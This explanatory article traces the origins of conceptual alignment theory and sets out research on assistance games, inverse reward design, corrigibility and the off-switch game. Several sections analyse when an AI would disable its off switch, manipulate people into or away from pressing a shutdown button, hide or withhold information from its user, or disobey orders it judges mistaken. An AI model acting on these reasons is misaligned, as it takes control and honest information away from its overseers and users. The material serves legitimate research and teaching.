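# Alignment theory from Western universities: did it need forums and philanthropy?

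## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of the work consists of experiments in which researchers train a model, probe it and measure how it behaves. Another part, conceptual alignment theory, consists of arguments, definitions and theorems about how an AI system's aims can differ from people's and how people could prevent that. One example is a theorem that gives the conditions under which a machine has no reason to stop its owner from switching it off. A jailbreak benchmark, which measures how often hostile prompts get a chatbot to break its rules, doesn't count as conceptual theory because its result describes particular trained models and may change with the next one.

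"AI safety" is a much looser term than "alignment theory". It covers interpreting models, testing for dangerous capabilities and a good deal of policy. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on which topics belong to it. This matters because people who argue about the origins of alignment theory often argue about the origins of AI safety instead.

People in or near the field often say that alignment theory could only have developed on internet forums and with donors' money, as much of it did. The forums are LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where researchers post work without formal peer review. Many of the donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The strongest version, the necessity claim, is that nobody would have produced this theory if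 either forum publishing or philanthropic funding had been missing. A donor-funded theorem whose authors did not rely on any forum would be enough to refute the half of the claim about forums.

### A robot that fetches coffee

Most of the theorems use a few concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. One example of an agent is a kitchen robot whose owner wants coffee. At any moment the world is in some state (coffee delivered or not, vase intact or broken), and the robot picks an action, such as going around the table or cutting across the room. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such choices over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards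 count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

The reward function gives a number to each pair of state and action, and the agent tries to make their total large over time. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

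In a made-up example, the robot earns 10 points for delivering coffee and loses 1 for every attempt, and γ is 0.9. The long way succeeds 80% of the time, and after a spill the robot tries again. The value V of always going the long way satisfies V = −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 8.5. The short cut succeeds 90% of the time but knocks over the owner's vase. Its value satisfies V = −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 8.8. So the optimal policy breaks the vase, because the owner forgot to include it in the reward function. A one-point penalty for breaking it would have made the long way optimal.

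If the owner has an off switch, a robot that is switched off collects no more points, so its value from then on is 0. Suppose the robot loses 2 points by disabling the switch, and expects the owner to press it otherwise. Disabling the switch is then the better policy by more than 6 points. This result follows from maximising a fixed reward, without any survival instinct, and a good deal of alignment theory is about when it holds and what change to the model removes it.

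Mistakes like the one with the vase are easy to make. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. It earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it up again.

An alternative to writing the reward function by hand is to infer it from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined this task, inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000 as finding the reward function that a person is optimising, given measurements of their behaviour over time. A robot that watches its owner walk around the vase to the coffee machine every morning can infer that the owner values both the coffee and the vase. The method assumes that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, and even then many reward functions fit the same behaviour. One that gives zero to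 everything fits any behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself.

### From Wiener to the Alignment Forum

The basic worry is much older than the forums. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, wrote that if we use a machine we cannot easily interfere with, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In the same essay, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts, he warned that machines come closer to dominance as they grow more efficient. Five years later the British statistician I. J. Good argued that people would need to invent only the first "ultraintelligent" machine, because it could design still better ones, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Both men stated the problem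 but proved nothing about alignment, and for decades few researchers took it up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university post, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and started LessWrong in 2009. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper in 2003 with the now famous thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and opened the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. By 2015, according to a history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, activity on the site had dropped to a fraction of its peak, and a new team relaunched it in late 2017.

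AI safety received large sums while LessWrong was at its low point. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on AI, and it made its first research grants that year. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, decided to make AI safety a focus area in 2016. It became the field's dominant donor. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) describes the five-year grant it made in August 2016, which launched the centre (CHAI) under Stuart Russell.

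The Alignment Forum came last. Its predecessor, the Agent Foundations Forum, dates from about 2015. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the beta announcement to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of the site's main goals was to make it easier for newcomers to start technical alignment research. The Alignment Forum cannot have been necessary for anything published before 2018, including the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. For earlier work, "forum" in the claim has to mean LessWrong, the small Agent Foundations Forum or the mailing lists that came before them.

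The founders also explained why they built a website. In a passage reproduced in the EA Forum entry, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. They seem to have considered both options workable and chosen the one that looked better, so their explanation is a good argument for using forums but a weaker one for the claim that forums were necessary.

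### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, has made the most forceful claim for forums. In a late 2024 fundraising appeal for Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind both sites, he listed influential alignment posts with testimonials from researchers. He concluded that the "vast majority" of this work would not have been published without the Forum, and that its quality would have been lower. He added that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else, and gave the example of *What Failure Looks Like* by Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known theorists. Christiano had his own alignment blog but published that essay only on the Alignment Forum.

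Habryka was asking for about $3 million at the time, which is a reason for some caution, but the larger problem is that his sample consists of things people posted on his sites. It doesn't show what would have happened to theory written for conferences and journals. One of his own cases also supports a more modest conclusion. In 2018 Alex Zhu, an independent researcher, wrote a long explanation of Christiano's research programme. Habryka grants that Zhu might well have spent the same time understanding Christiano without a forum, but the write-up and Yudkowsky's reply to it would have been lost. In that case the forum usefully helped people share and criticize Christiano's theory, but the theory already existed.

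Open Philanthropy made a version of the argument about money when it explained the CHAI grant. It knew of no other funder likely to give the centre substantial support soon, and it understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new money. This is a claim about founding the centre, but Russell already had research funds from elsewhere, and the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues was circulating by June 2016, two months before the grant.

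The blogger Scott Alexander makes the broadest version of the claim. In his November 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, he credits the movement with having "founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it from nothing". He counts an achievement if effective altruists either paid for it or did the work, and he admits to grouping together effective altruism, the rationalist community around LessWrong and people alarmed about AI. By that rule, a theorem from a Berkeley professor with a philanthropic grant is an achievement of effective altruism even if the professor thought of it before applying for the money. The rule is therefore suitable for listing what a movement has supported, but it can't show that the theorem depended on the movement.

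Writers with no stake in praising the movement give a partly similar account. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, traces modern alignment to Yudkowsky and credits Bostrom and Russell with bringing it to mainstream researchers. It quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who recalls that until quite recently most academics saw the subject as "very fringe". *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) lists web forums and career advice among the mechanisms that spread the field's ideas, along with forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

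The opposition is more scattered. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post based on 323 dated events, rejects as "too tidy" the familiar story in which a few philosophers raised the alarm and language models then brought in everyone else. Its earliest event is the opening of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and it finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That shift came too late to support the theory of the 2010s, when, according to the same data, Open Philanthropy dominated the field's funding. The post also warns that its counts reflect what was collected.

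Some effective altruists go further and deny that their own community did most of the useful work. They argue that universities employ so many computer scientists that academic research may rival the community's contribution, even if only a small fraction of it bears on advanced AI and each piece helps far less than one written for the purpose. Others reply that alignment needs focused attention, and that people who are trying to do something else rarely solve its core problems. The two sides disagree about how well research transfers to a problem it wasn't meant to address. But much of the academic work they discuss concerns robustness, software verification and the interpretation of trained models. Even if all of it transferred perfectly, that would show that universities contribute to AI safety but wouldn't settle where the theorems came from.

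### Four ways to be academic

Calling a piece of theory "academic" can mean that its author worked at a university, that it appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, that ordinary research funders paid for it, or that the idea came from an academic community. Work often meets some of these criteria but not others. Andrew Critch was at CHAI, a research center at UC Berkeley, when he published a much-discussed analysis on LessWrong of how multiple interacting AI systems could fail together. *An Alignment Journal* announces nearly the reverse, an academic journal with philanthropic funding and an editorial board from the alignment community.

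The author's workplace and the venue are easy to check because papers list both. Funding is harder to check because most research has several funders. Before CHAI existed, Russell's funding came from the Future of Life Institute, DARPA (the US Defense Department's research agency) and the Leverhulme Trust. The Trust is also a charity, and it funds research in all academic subjects. If its grants counted as philanthropy in the sense of the claim, much of British scholarship would depend on philanthropy. The claim is only interesting if it refers to donors who gave because they feared what advanced AI might do.

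Tracing an idea to a community is harder still, though citations help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues place their work in a tradition that includes Wiener, inverse reinforcement learning and the economics of employers and employees, such as Steven Kerr's 1975 paper "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". For the long-term stakes of the problem, they cite Bostrom's 2014 book. The paper's mathematics therefore has academic origins, but part of its motivation came from a philosopher with ties to both academia and the forums. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the British government's 2023 AI summit, was struck that officials and researchers he met in China sorted AI risks into much the same categories as a LessWrong post, but he said he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal.

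### Three ways to be necessary

"Necessary" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that without forums and philanthropists, the ideas would never have arisen, would have arisen later, or would have been fewer.

If the claim is that the ideas could not have arisen at all without forums and philanthropy, one clear counterexample refutes it. Wiener and Good show that academics could state the problem unaided, and Kerr and the economists show that they could study misdirected incentives in detail when the agents were human, but none of this work includes a theorem about machines. A proper counterexample would be a formal result about the aims of AI systems from researchers with neither the donors' money nor ties to the forums. A result from researchers without the money but with forum ties would count against the claim that philanthropy was needed, and a result from researchers with the money but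 no forum ties would count against the claim that forums were.

The CHAI grant is unusually informative about delay. Russell had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for a grant of comparable size. Open Philanthropy did not expect a decision until some months after January 2017 and thought the competition was stiff, so it chose not to wait. With public money alone, the centre would have opened perhaps a year later, or possibly not at all. Forums may also have saved time by making the field easier to learn. Habryka estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to understand the field from public writing, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020 the best posts on LessWrong had cut this to 20 or 30. His figures are guesses, but Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, agreed about the direction, writing in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had raised the field's teaching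 materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

The claim that there would have been less theory is the easiest to believe but the hardest to measure. One can count the influential papers that had forum authors or philanthropic funding, but some of them might have been written anyway. Donors look for people who are already interested. Open Philanthropy backed Russell because he seemed more focused on these risks than any comparably senior academic it knew of, which suggests that he would have kept working on them with a smaller budget and fewer students. Once a donor has funded most of the people who care about a problem, few unfunded people remain for comparison.

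## What is an assistance game, and what did the Berkeley papers prove about it?

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine both work for the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and presented it in 2016 at NeurIPS, one of the main peer-reviewed conferences in machine learning.

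"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" starts from two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that the robot can end up wanting its owner's coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to get reward for the human, so that it only has to learn what she finds rewarding. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method expects people to act efficiently, but making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach anyone to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if the first cups are undrinkable, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. The standard method doesn't allow for any of this because the robot only watches.

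### The game

A CIRL game is a Markov decision process with a second player and a hidden parameter. It has these parts:

- a set S of world states
- one set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and another for the robot, Aᴿ
- a probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) of each next state, given what both players do
- a set Θ of possible values of a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the same for both players
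- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ) and a discount factor γ

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot doesn't, though both know P₀. At every step, they both see the state, act and see what the other did. In the kitchen example, θ could be how much the owner cares about the vase. A robot that starts out unsure of θ has a reason to watch her closely, and she has a reason to make her wishes obvious, although the rules don't explicitly call for learning or teaching. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues also had a machine help with a hidden goal, but it treated the human as part of the environment, so she had no incentive to teach.

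Games in which several players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general, and the known algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL games are easier, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Their proof uses a device from control theory, a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". The coordinator therefore faces a standard problem for a single decision-maker, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which only θ is hidden. This POMDP has only |S| × |Θ| states, and for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns as much reward.

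It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each value. The problem is still hard because the coordinator chooses among rules, and with 3 human actions and 10 possible values of θ there are already 59,049 of them.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game with two moves to show that expert demonstrations can be a poor way to teach. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

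A human who acts as if she were alone makes two paperclips when θ is above 0.5 and two staples when it is below. She has a reason to make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, since all three choices are then worth 1 point. If the robot expects this behaviour and sees two staples, it learns only that θ is below 0.5. The paper proves that the robot's best last move is to act on the average of its belief about θ. Here that average is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

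Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human makes two staples, she earns 1.02 points and the robot's 90 staples earn 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1 point, 0.02 less than before, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51.

The same calculation gives the full range of θ in which she should make one of each. For θ below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. One of each is better once θ passes 41/92, about 0.446, and by symmetry it stays better up to 51/92, about 0.554. If the robot knows that she is teaching in this way, it infers from one of each that θ lies in that range. The average is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each, and neither player can do better by changing policy.

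The human's move earns a little reward and also gives the robot information about θ. An expert who acts as if alone considers only the reward, so a robot watching her almost never learns that she is close to indifferent, which it needs to know before making a much larger choice. The theorem establishes only that games like this exist. Teaching gains little in this one, raising the total reward from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over all values of θ.

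The gap was clearer in a larger experiment. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode, and then the robot steered itself from a random starting point. The expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. An approximate version of the best teaching policy visited both rewarding areas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled 500 settings of the reward parameters, with rewards that depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map. The teaching policy did better on every measure, including regret, the reward lost because the robot doesn't know the true θ. Because the "human" was an algorithm in both conditions, the result is about how people should teach rather than how they actually teach.

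A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected behaviour somewhere between random and perfect. If it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from what it sees, and if it expects perfection, too many values of θ would have produced the same path.

### Two players who have not agreed on a code

An optimal pair of policies is the best the human and the robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before she learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both to follow such a plan is "clearly infeasible in reality", and leave the problem to future work. Several codes may be equally good, and the human may use one while the robot interprets her by another.

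Ten years later a Berkeley group that includes Russell gave the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for this problem, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). The two players repeat a short game many times. In each round the human has some preference and acts on it, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both collect the reward. The algorithms are measured against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. With 10 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs to search, but the algorithms are guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e of the best pair's reward, about 63%. They work because the human changes her policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly.

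Halving the average shortfall from that 63% takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the players start with a shared code. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The players don't need to agree on a code in advance, but the human has to run a prescribed learning algorithm of her own.

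A robot that keeps assuming expert behaviour from the human can become impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give an example in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, a human who wants shape A has to put the next block at the side, while one who wants shape B could equally well put it at the side or on top. A block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of A. If the robot gave A a probability of less than a third beforehand, it still considers B more likely, and it builds B whatever the human does.

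A robot that expects to be taught does better because it reasons that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make this clear, so a block at the side must mean A. For games in which both players can work out independently which action goes with which goal, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies and resolves the robot's uncertainty after a single human action. They tested the method only on the block-building example, and many real tasks don't have such a clear match between goals and actions.

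### When the owner writes the reward function

People also give machines explicit instructions, and these can be wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants. The function is evidence only about the situations she had in mind when she wrote it. In the same year, the group used a smaller game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off.

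They call the written function the proxy. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better it works, by her true standards, in the environment where she trains the robot. The probability of a proxy is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true reward the robot would earn in training by following it, and β is how reliably the designer chooses a good proxy. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward function, given the proxy she wrote.

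Their example is a robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks about lava. Because those maps contain no lava, a reward function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour on them. The robot should therefore consider both possible, whatever the proxy implies about lava. In the kitchen example, a test in a room without a vase would have given the robot no information about how its owner feels about vases.

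Uncertainty about the reward function makes no difference if the robot maximizes its expected reward, because that is the same as maximizing the average of the candidate functions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues made the robot plan cautiously instead. It sampled candidate reward functions and picked the path that did best if the worst of them was true at each step. On maps that were 5% lava, this robot mostly avoided the lava, while a robot that took the proxy literally often didn't. The method worked about as well when the robot had only raw 50-dimensional sensor readings and no lava detector. It worked much less well when a classifier had first sorted the terrain into the types the designer knew about.

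The paper's main contributions are a definition and an experiment, and it has no theorem that guarantees safety. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The robot can't be expected to do well unless the candidate reward functions include one close to the true one. The model also doesn't account for designers who repeatedly make the same kind of mistake.

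### Does the model work outside toy problems?

For years assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer and took place on small grids. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A player sees the blueprint of a house, and an assistant who can't see it helps to build the house. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both gain a point for every block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for every mistake.

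A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, nearly everything the assistant built was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. With much extra engineering, the assistant contributed 7% of the house. Part of that engineering was rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from placing any.

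Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses those predictions to simulate the results of different actions. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house. The pair finished 80% of the house with 158 human actions, while the human alone finished 71% with 200.

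The assistant needs a model of how people play, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. The models that assumed people maximize reward predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. With this simulated human, AssistanceZero's assistant cut human actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper saved only about 4. Sixteen participants then rated the assistants for helpfulness on a five-point scale. AssistanceZero's assistant averaged 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and an experienced human player 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone.

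This is good evidence that assistance games can be solved at a much larger scale than before, but weaker evidence that they are better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is the usual way of training chatbots, in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistance game removes the incentive to fool the people who judge, because the reward depends on what the user really wants. But they did not run RLHF, which they considered a poor fit for Minecraft. They also avoided the coordination problem by fixing a model of the human and finding the best response to it, so the quality of the assistant is limited by the quality of that model.

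For chatbots, they suggest treating messages as actions and a description of the user's task as θ. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a similar idea for language-model agents that can talk to a user as well as act. Its "conversational assistance game" represents the user's intent in ordinary language. The agent again relies on a fixed model of the user, but the simulated users in the tests differ from that model, as real users would.

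### An aligned assistant that hides things

The 2016 theorem assumes that both players can see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, from Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University, dropped that assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). They asked whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever hide information from her. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given her more information.

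An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. Suppose it installs some software that works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 point if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without an error log, her best choice is to skip the experiment and earn nothing. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has worked, for an average of half a point, so the assistant should turn the log on.

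An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may have to interfere with what she sees. Suppose she is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her system. If it can't send her a message, its best move is to delete the incompatible ones from the list. Emmons and colleagues proved that in some games every optimal pair of policies includes such interference. They reconciled this with a classic result in decision theory, that more information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, by looking at the assistant's policy as a whole. A human who knows that the assistant always deletes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. When interference is judged by the whole policy, every game has at least one optimal pair without it.

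The assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. For example, a user may be choosing between two computers that both have ordinary processors, while the assistant needs to know whether she prefers graphics processors for later jobs. If it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, it can learn her preference from her choice. The assistant would not need to interfere in this way if the two could exchange messages without time or effort and understand them perfectly. But messages take up people's time and people misunderstand some of them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to matter in practice.

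Human error can be a reason to interfere even when neither side has private information. In their example, one of two command options is better by either 1 point or 7, and the human is more likely to choose wrongly when the difference looks small. A full manual gives the exact difference. A short summary shows only which option is better, so she expects a difference of 4. With the error rate they chose, she earns about 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so an assistant acting in her interest withholds the manual.

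## Does uncertainty about human wishes keep a machine willing to be switched off?

The coffee robot with a fixed reward function gained by disabling its off switch. In an assistance game, a robot that sees its owner reach for the switch learns that whatever it was about to do was probably a bad idea. In 2016 Berkeley researchers, working on a problem that had come from a nonprofit, built a small model to find out when this gives the robot enough reason to leave the switch alone.

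### Corrigibility as MIRI posed it

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues named the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). Three of the four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. MIRI announced the paper in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and it appeared the following January at a workshop of the AAAI conference, one of the main academic meetings on AI.

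"Corrigibility" calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, although most goals would give it a reason to resist. At a minimum, it lets its programmers change it or turn it off and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs its safety devices when they break, or at least reports the fault, and it stays correctable when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

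Soares and colleagues studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes much as a reward function does, that would meet five conditions:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
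- Otherwise it does its normal job.

The obvious approach is to score the agent on its job if nobody presses the button and on shutting down if somebody does. If the agent expects 10 points for working undisturbed and 4 for shutting down on command, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, for example by hiding a fault. If shutting down earns 15 points instead, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, for example by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues proved that a shutdown score that is too low or too high creates such incentives even when the manipulation loses the agent some points. Equal scores remove both incentives in this example, but Soares and colleagues found no scoring function that met all five conditions. Elliott Thornley, at Oxford, later proved theorems that extended the difficulty to a much wider class of agents.

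They also considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function, but doubted that this would work. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction, expecting that they can tell it if they are unhappy with the results. The agent has an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

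### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried uncertainty anyway. Their paper appeared in 2017 at IJCAI, another major AI conference. In their model, a robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to get as much utility as possible for her, but it has only a probability distribution over U. It has three options:

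- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human who knows U lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and on average it is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Acting at once is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0, so the best the robot can do without her is max(E[U], 0). In every case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as E[U] and 0 too:

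E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This follows from the classic result that free information never hurts a single decision-maker, since the human's decision gives the robot free information about U.

Suppose, for illustration, that U is +60 or −40 with equal chance. Acting at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot waits, the human approves the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth half of 60, or 30. The robot therefore prefers to wait, even though it expects the action to be good on average.

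This works only because her choice depends on U. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would be worth only some fraction of the 10 points, and the robot would do better to act.

The theorem also assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving a machine this aim is itself a difficult open problem.

### When the human makes mistakes

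Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e. She then approves the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 60(1 − e) − 0.5 × 40e, or 30 − 50e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4.

A more confident robot tolerates much less human error. If it is 90% sure that U is +60, by the same calculation it waits only if she errs less than about 7% of the time. At 99% the limit is about 0.7%. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even if she never errs, and does worse by waiting if she sometimes does.

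Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is clear about its task and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, the advantage of waiting is

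Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done without her. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her decisions depend strongly on U. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

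Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, solved the game for any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) took up a different question in *Should Robots be Obedient?* A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. They studied a robot that infers what a human wants from her series of orders, and proved that the best robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. With anyone else, a robot that acts on its best estimate of her preferences does better for her on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right for her.

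### When the robot's model is wrong

That result assumes that the robot has the right model of what people can want. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. If the model includes features that don't matter to the human, the robot is more obedient than it should be but eventually outperforms a blindly obedient one. If the model leaves out features the human cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than if it had followed every order. For example, a robot whose model omits vases would treat an order to take a longer route to avoid one as a mistake.

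They therefore recommend erring on the side of obedience and propose a test. The robot first obeys a number of orders, ten in their experiment, and then checks whether its own method of inference would have agreed with orders like these. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argued that a shutdown button should work even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. MIRI funded the paper, which appeared in 2018 at a peer-reviewed conference on AI and ethics. In its main example, a safe action is worth 1 point, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it.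 Half the time it loses 50 points, which lowers the average score across all games by 2.5 points, more than the other outcomes can make up.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down is worth less than carrying on. It is still uncertain about what the human wants, but every possibility it considers is wrong. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can get 0.9 points on average. Hard-coding fails, however, if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can shut it down. Carey also tried giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would have received by continuing. That worked when taking such a route slightly reduced the robot's reward, but failed when it increased the reward even slightly.

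The test that Milli and colleagues proposed catches some of these errors, but Carey replied that a robot might treat a good action and a bad one as the same. By its own measure, it would predict the human's orders perfectly, so it would pass the test and keep choosing the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore every instruction to do so.

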